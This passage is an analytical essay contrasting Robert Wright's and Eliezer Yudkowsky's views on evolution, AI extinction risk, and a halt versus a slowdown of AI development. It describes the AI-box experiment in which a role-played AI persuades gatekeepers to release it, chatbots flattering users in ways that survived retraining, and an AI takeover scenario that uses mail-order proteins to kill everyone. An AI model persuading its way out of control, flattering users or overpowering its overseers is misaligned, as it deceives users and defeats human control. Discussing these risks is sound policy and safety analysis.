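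Wright never entirely gave in. In 2016 he still maintained that Dennett had accepted development as a valid place to look for evidence of design. That claim is true, and much more modest than Wright's original announcement. In 2026 he told Shapira that he had thought Dennett conceded more than Dennett later admitted, but that he wouldn't dispute it now that Dennett is dead.

### Coyne's objections

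The evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne had called Wright's book on religion "creationism for liberals" in 2009, and he was no less critical of the New York Times essay. In *Robert Wright in the NYT* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016), he wrote that nobody could test for alien zookeepers or a simulated universe, and that both add to an account that works without them. He added that showing something is logically possible does not make it probable. He also thought that a purpose requires a mind with some outcome in view, and that any process, even water freezing into a snowflake, looks in hindsight as if it had been heading for its result.

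Wright's summary of *Nonzero* contains an answer to the snowflake example. He thinks evolution gathers information about its surroundings and uses it to reach the same end in another way, which ice crystals don't do. This distinguishes evolution from snowflakes but not from the bread supply.

Coyne's remark about intelligence is harder to answer. He wrote that humanlike intelligence has arisen only once on Earth, but so have feathers and elephants' trunks, which nobody considers the point of evolution. Wright could reply that feathers are one way of flying and that flight evolved repeatedly, or that crows and octopuses became clever independently of apes. But his global brain depends on a species that can build technology such as radios, which neither crows nor octopuses have done.

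Wright and Coyne also disagreed about what Wright was claiming. In *Defending 'The Evolution of God'*, Wright accused Coyne of not having read the book carefully. His fuller reply, which Coyne quotes in Why Evolution Is True's *Response to Robert Wright* (2009), said that any God in the book would have started the system and then left it alone, guiding it only as Henry Ford "guides" every Ford. Coyne replied that Ford left the driving to the customer, whereas Wright's God seems to have installed an autopilot. The comparison is fair in that Wright does think the outcome was likely from the start, but he calls himself an agnostic, and a predictable outcome doesn't commit him to a God. Coyne seems to have found Wright's hedging as irritating as his thesis. After watching Wright defend the essay to Michael Shermer, he complained in Why Evolution Is True's *Michael Shermer and Robert Wright on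 evolution and “purpose”* (2017) that Wright would not say what the purpose was or where it came from.

### How listeners judged the 2010 exchange

Wright presented much less of this case to Yudkowsky than he had to his readers. One LessWrong commenter thought Wright had generously asked helpful questions about Yudkowsky's field, but that Yudkowsky had not done the same for him. Instead, Yudkowsky drew him into an unfamiliar discussion of optimization processes and what each theory should predict, so almost none of the evidence in Wright's books came up. The commenter also suspected that people judging a debate tend to favour the speaker whose ideas they already know, who on LessWrong was Yudkowsky.

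The missing evidence would mostly have supported Wright's claim about direction. He could have described how Greek city-states that once enslaved and massacred one another's citizens came to treat fellow Greeks better, partly because they needed allies against Persia. Examples like this support his view that people extend moral concern as they come to depend on one another, but they aren't evidence about who or what might have set up natural selection.

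Wright's account of the conversation is warmer than the commenter's. He told Shapira that he had been trying to convince Yudkowsky of an argument of his own, presumably this one, and that Yudkowsky was very open-minded about it, though "not necessarily persuaded".

### Direction and cooperation over AI

In 2026 Wright described himself as an agnostic who thinks a larger purpose is more probable than some other agnostics do. He is confident only about the direction of evolution, from single cells to larger organisms, then to societies, and now perhaps to a global community. He told Shapira that he leaves open whether there is a purpose, and whether a god behind it would be good or bad. He also mentioned the view that evolution's purpose might be to produce conscious machines that replace us, but said he would still like people to stick around and be happy.

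The direction matters to Wright because he thinks humanity can handle AI well only as a cohesive global community. Groups have often united against a common enemy, but the whole planet doesn't have one. In his summary of *Nonzero*, Wright looked for another way to unite people in the psychologist Muzafer Sherif's experiment at a boys' summer camp. Sherif set two groups against each other in contests until they rioted, then gave them shared problems, such as a broken-down truck and a failed water supply. The hostility faded, and some of the boys became lasting friends. But every boy could see that the truck had stopped and none stood to gain by keeping it broken, whereas governments disagree about how dangerous AI is and each may hope to benefit by getting ahead.

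Shapira objected more basically that Wright drew his patterns from living things, which get sick, need sleep and depend on one another. Shapira expects the patterns to fail once something non-biological can copy itself. Wright replied that he had never promised a good God, which doesn't really answer the objection. People have mostly learned to get along with strangers they needed something from, but a superintelligence that ran its own power stations and factories might need nothing from us. The United States and China fit Wright's pattern much better, because each can badly hurt the other and both would lose from a catastrophe.

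## Yudkowsky's call for a halt and Wright's case for a slowdown

Yudkowsky and Wright now both think AI is advancing too fast, though neither was campaigning to halt or slow it in 2010. Yudkowsky wants a *halt*, meaning an indefinite, enforced, worldwide stop to developing the most advanced AI. Wright wants a *slowdown*, which might include a temporary pause in the largest training runs.

### From Friendly AI to a halt

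Wright's description of the 2010 Yudkowsky as midway between singularity enthusiast and doomer is about half right. Yudkowsky had been an enthusiast. According to the New Statesman (2025), he wrote "Coding a Transhuman AI" in early adulthood, and it attracted enough collaborators for him to found the Singularity Institute, which aimed to create a transhuman AI. In blog posts from 2008, he recalled having assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it.

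Yudkowsky dropped that assumption long before he met Wright, and Shapira was right that the change came well before 2010. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky ran an experiment in 2002 in which someone played an AI trapped in a box and had two hours to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out. The gatekeepers knew that the AI was dangerous to humanity, but at least two released it anyway.

In 2010 Yudkowsky still had hope. He treated Friendly AI as a research problem. Someone had to work out how an AI could keep good goals while rewriting itself, before a less careful group built a superintelligence. He was still fairly hopeful in 2016, when he told Horgan in a Scientific American interview that good outcomes would not happen by default but that people could bring them about through hard work. When Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world, Yudkowsky gave a long list of economic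 reforms, then suggested a Manhattan Project for AI on an island, with hedge-fund salaries, where researchers could share their work without publishing it and speeding up everyone else. He did not suggest a ban, and he couldn't see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet full of computers.

Yudkowsky lost hope before he changed his mind about laws. Lawfare quotes a 2022 post in which he called survival "unattainable". In February 2023, he told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that ChatGPT was no threat but that a later system would probably kill everyone. The *Full Transcript* begins with a warning from host Ryan Sean Adams not to listen unless you are ready for an existential crisis. His co-host, David Hoffman, says they gave up on their agenda partway through because nothing else seemed to matter.

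Yudkowsky called for a halt the following month in an article for TIME. In notes he added later, he wrote that he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal and that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options.

Wright's phrase therefore fits Yudkowsky's hopes and politics better than his view of the danger, although the largest changes in both came well after 2010. Wright remembers Yudkowsky saying he had been "rethinking this thing", which may have referred to the change of mind Yudkowsky blogged about in 2008. Yudkowsky is also still partly an enthusiast. In 2025 he told Sigal Samuel, who interviewed him for Vox's *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, that superintelligence was our only hope of eventually colonising the galaxies. He still thinks aligning a superintelligence is possible in principle.

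### The argument for stopping

In March 2023, more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought the pause was better than nothing but refused to sign, and he explained why in his TIME article. He and Soares made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they conclude that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

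Their argument assumes that AI will not level off at human ability. Yudkowsky had told Horgan that an intelligence explosion depends on whether each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to a bigger one. He expected that it would, partly because chess programs had kept improving after they overtook people, and partly because human brains are not vastly bigger than chimpanzee brains. Neither fact proves that AI research would accelerate this way, since it needs scarce chips and slow experiments as well as intelligence.

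Developers also cannot set an AI's goals directly or inspect the system afterwards to read what they are. Yudkowsky describes the systems as "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", and he and Soares argue that companies grow them instead of building them. Samuel gives the example of chatbots that flattered users into believing they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. Nobody trained the chatbots to do that, and ChatGPT will answer, if asked, that it shouldn't. Companies tried to train the flattery out, but it persisted. This is decent evidence that a model can describe good behaviour correctly and still behave badly. But people noticed the flattery and could work on it, because the chatbots were too weak to stop them.

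Yudkowsky thinks instrumental convergence would give a superintelligence with its own goals reason to get rid of people, and he is sure it would succeed. He compared the contest to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. On Bankless, he described one way it might happen. The AI would email orders to a laboratory that makes proteins on demand, then pay someone to mix the proteins that arrive in the mail, producing microscopic machines that copy themselves using air and sunlight. A few days later, everyone on Earth would die in the same second.

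Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that battles and elections may be too complex for any intelligence to predict or control perfectly, and that chess is a poor model for them. This is a good objection to a takeover by persuasion or conventional war, but a weaker one to a plague, which would not require the AI to predict battles or elections. However, designing a new kind of microbe would probably take many failed experiments, which people might notice.

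The premise that most strongly rules out a mere slowdown is that humanity gets only one try. Engineers can study a collapsed bridge and build a better one, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone. The natural reply is that developers will get plenty of practice on weaker systems. Lawfare lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions the book leaves open. Yudkowsky's side can answer that a system too weak to take over reveals little about how a stronger one would behave.

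How much people can learn from weaker systems depends on how fast AI improves. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) traces part of the disagreement over AI risk to Yudkowsky and Soares's belief that an AI could go from harmless to deadly within hours. If that change took ten years, people would see some partial failures first, and a slowdown would give them longer to study each one. Asterisk's review *More Was Possible* similarly argues that even mildly different stories about an AI takeover call for different policies.

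Yudkowsky wanted the halt to be indefinite because he expected safety research to take decades. It took more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He wanted it to be worldwide because a company that stopped alone would leave the work to its rivals. He wanted it to begin at once because nobody knows which training run will produce an AI capable of killing everyone. Companies have since released many systems far stronger than GPT-4, and none has done so. He never claimed that the next model would, but a halt in 2023 would have deprived the world of all the benefits of those systems.

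Yudkowsky would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone, including armies, can use for training. The cap would have to keep falling as researchers found more efficient methods. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and better methods halve that number every year, it will take about 98 chips in ten years (100,000/2¹⁰). That few could fit in a basement, so inspectors could no longer check only a few enormous buildings. A ban on the research itself would slow the halving, but ideas are much harder to track than chips. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept that monitoring would have to reach this far, because their book suggests monitoring anyone who has more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. Reason's review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, objects that militarised international bodies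 enforcing such a ban would put the world on a "permanent wartime footing". That seems a fair description, and such measures would be justified only if the danger is close to what Yudkowsky thinks it is.

### The odds of extinction

Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel they were "above 95 percent". These estimates are unusually high even among people who worry about AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected other estimates, including one from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic.

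| Who | What the estimate covers | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Superintelligence kills everyone | 99.5% |
| Soares | Superintelligence kills everyone | Above 95% |
| Scott Alexander | AI kills everyone | Below 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction within ten years | Above 10% |
| Wright | Total extinction within 100 years | Closer to 5% than to 0 |

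Small differences between estimates of the risk don't mean much. *The Problem*, MIRI's statement of the case that AI threatens human extinction, quotes Hinton putting the risk at 10% over the next twenty years on one occasion and the "existential threat" at more than 50% on another.

The gap between Yudkowsky and Wright is much too large to explain that way. Part of it could come from the wording, since Yudkowsky's figure is conditional on somebody building a superintelligence and Wright's includes the possibility of a century in which nobody does. But if Wright agreed with Yudkowsky about what a superintelligence would do, his 5% would mean he saw only about a 5% chance of anyone building one. He expects AI to keep improving quickly, so he evidently thinks people would have a good chance of surviving a superintelligence.

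A figure of 99.5% is hard to defend. Yudkowsky himself reminded Horgan that adding details to a story can only make it less probable. Besides the question about what happens before the first superhuman AI, Lawfare raises two more: how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would overthrow humanity. Someone who is 90% sure of the pessimistic answer to each of the three, and treats them as independent, should be 0.9³ or about 73% sure of the conclusion. Reaching 99.5% takes more than 99.8% confidence in every answer. Yudkowsky's side can reply that the answers are connected, and that so many routes lead to the same disaster that blocking one hardly helps. That is a reason to choose a high number, but not one as high as 99.5%.

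Wright's figure is shaky too. He first gave it as the chance of total extinction. Shapira then asked about a broader outcome, a world a century from now without modern humans living decent lives. Wright answered "4 or 5%", though the broader outcome should be more likely. When Shapira said that nuclear war alone made it likelier than that, Wright replied that seven people wandering around in the rubble would not count as extinction, so he was apparently still answering the question about extinction.

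### The nearer danger

Wright is much more worried about disasters that people would survive. He told Shapira that things had a better than even chance of getting "really bad" within ten to thirty years, and that something worse than the Second World War was quite possible within twenty-five years. He finds it "disturbingly likely" that life will be dystopian in about eight years.

Wright expects AI to upset jobs, schools, family life, romance and mental health all at once, even if no AI takes over. Even if everyone who loses a job finds another, having so many people look for work at the same time would be a shock. Frightened people tend to turn to authoritarian leaders, as many Germans did between the wars, and AI would give those leaders excellent tools for surveillance and persuasion. He told Rozenshtein that this disruption was in a way more important in the near term than AI going rogue.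 His book spends longer on rogue AI because he thinks readers need more persuading about it.

Going slower helps if the danger is that society cannot adapt in time. When AI companies complain that regulation would slow them down, Wright would like the answer to be "that's a feature, not a bug". Albergotti (2025) noted in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that Yudkowsky and Soares don't offer building AI more slowly as an option. They think a delay is useful only if someone solves alignment in the meantime, because otherwise everyone dies a few years later.

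However, Wright's remedy doesn't quite fit his diagnosis. A pause in large training runs would still let companies put their existing models into every office and school. He told Shapira not to worry, because change would continue briskly even during a pause. But that change would cause much of the upheaval Wright fears. A pause would prevent only the additional upheaval from models not yet trained.

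### Racing China

The usual argument against slowing down is that China would get ahead. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*, reports that Wright called this way of thinking a "suicidal ideology". Wright was mainly criticizing Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who believes democracies must reach superintelligence first. He accepts that Amodei is sincere, but thinks some others in Silicon Valley mention China only to fend off regulators.

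He expects a race to backfire at home, because faster AI progress causes more disorder, which helps would-be dictators. A country could lose its democracy while racing to protect it. He also fears a race would end in war. He told Rozenshtein about the paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a co-author. If two nuclear powers both believe, even wrongly, that the first to build a superintelligence will dominate the world, the one slightly behind has a strong reason to attack before it loses.

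Wright also doubts that China wants to impose its system of government on anyone. He pointed out that it has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, whereas the United States has done so under successive presidents. But past restraint is weak evidence of what any government would do with power that no state has ever had.

Yudkowsky also opposes a race between the United States and China, because he sees nothing for either country to win. In TIME, he called superintelligence a technology that "can have no true owner". He wanted the United States to make clear to China that it was not seeking an advantage.

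Rozenshtein objected that even the fiercest China hawks would cooperate if they could, and asked what institutions would make that possible. Wright wants formal inspections and what he calls "organic transparency", the knowledge countries pick up about each other when they are fully engaged and on good terms. He admits this would be harder than nuclear arms control. It would also be slow, and he estimates that dystopia may be only eight years away.

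### Whether enforcement could start a war

Shapira asked whether Wright would support a pause treaty enforced by drones that could carry out airstrikes on violators. Wright said he could imagine that being "ultimately destabilizing". He would welcome a temporary pause in large training runs if both sides could see enough of each other's work to trust it. Without that visibility, he expects Americans to become convinced China is cheating and to demand pre-emptive strikes.

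Yudkowsky accepts a risk of war that Wright wants the agreement to eliminate. In TIME he wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some readers thought he was proposing nuclear strikes, and he added a note to deny it. He meant a conventional attack, which he thought countries should carry out even if the data centre's owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. He wanted a coalition to announce this policy well in advance, so that nobody would build a data centre thinking the others were bluffing. He mentioned Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the hard cases would be countries that have them.

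How much risk of war is worth running depends on the odds. Suppose that bombing a data centre removes a probability p that the AI inside will kill everyone, but creates a probability q of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. On average, the attack saves lives if

p > q/2, or equivalently q < 2p.

If p is 0.99, the attack is worthwhile even if war is certain, but if p is 0.05, the chance of war must be below 10%. Wright's 5% covers every AI project in the world for a century, so his figure for one building would be far lower. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for the attack, because extinction would prevent all of them from being born and a war probably would not.

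Much of their disagreement about airstrikes follows from their disagreement about extinction. But Wright's worry about suspicion would remain even if he accepted Yudkowsky's odds. A government that believed those odds would have good reason to bomb based on a doubtful intelligence report, and its rivals would know that.

Amodei has since moved some way towards Wright's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, he proposed laws that would require outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He still opposes a general pause. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is closer to Yudkowsky's proposal. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development in the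 United States.
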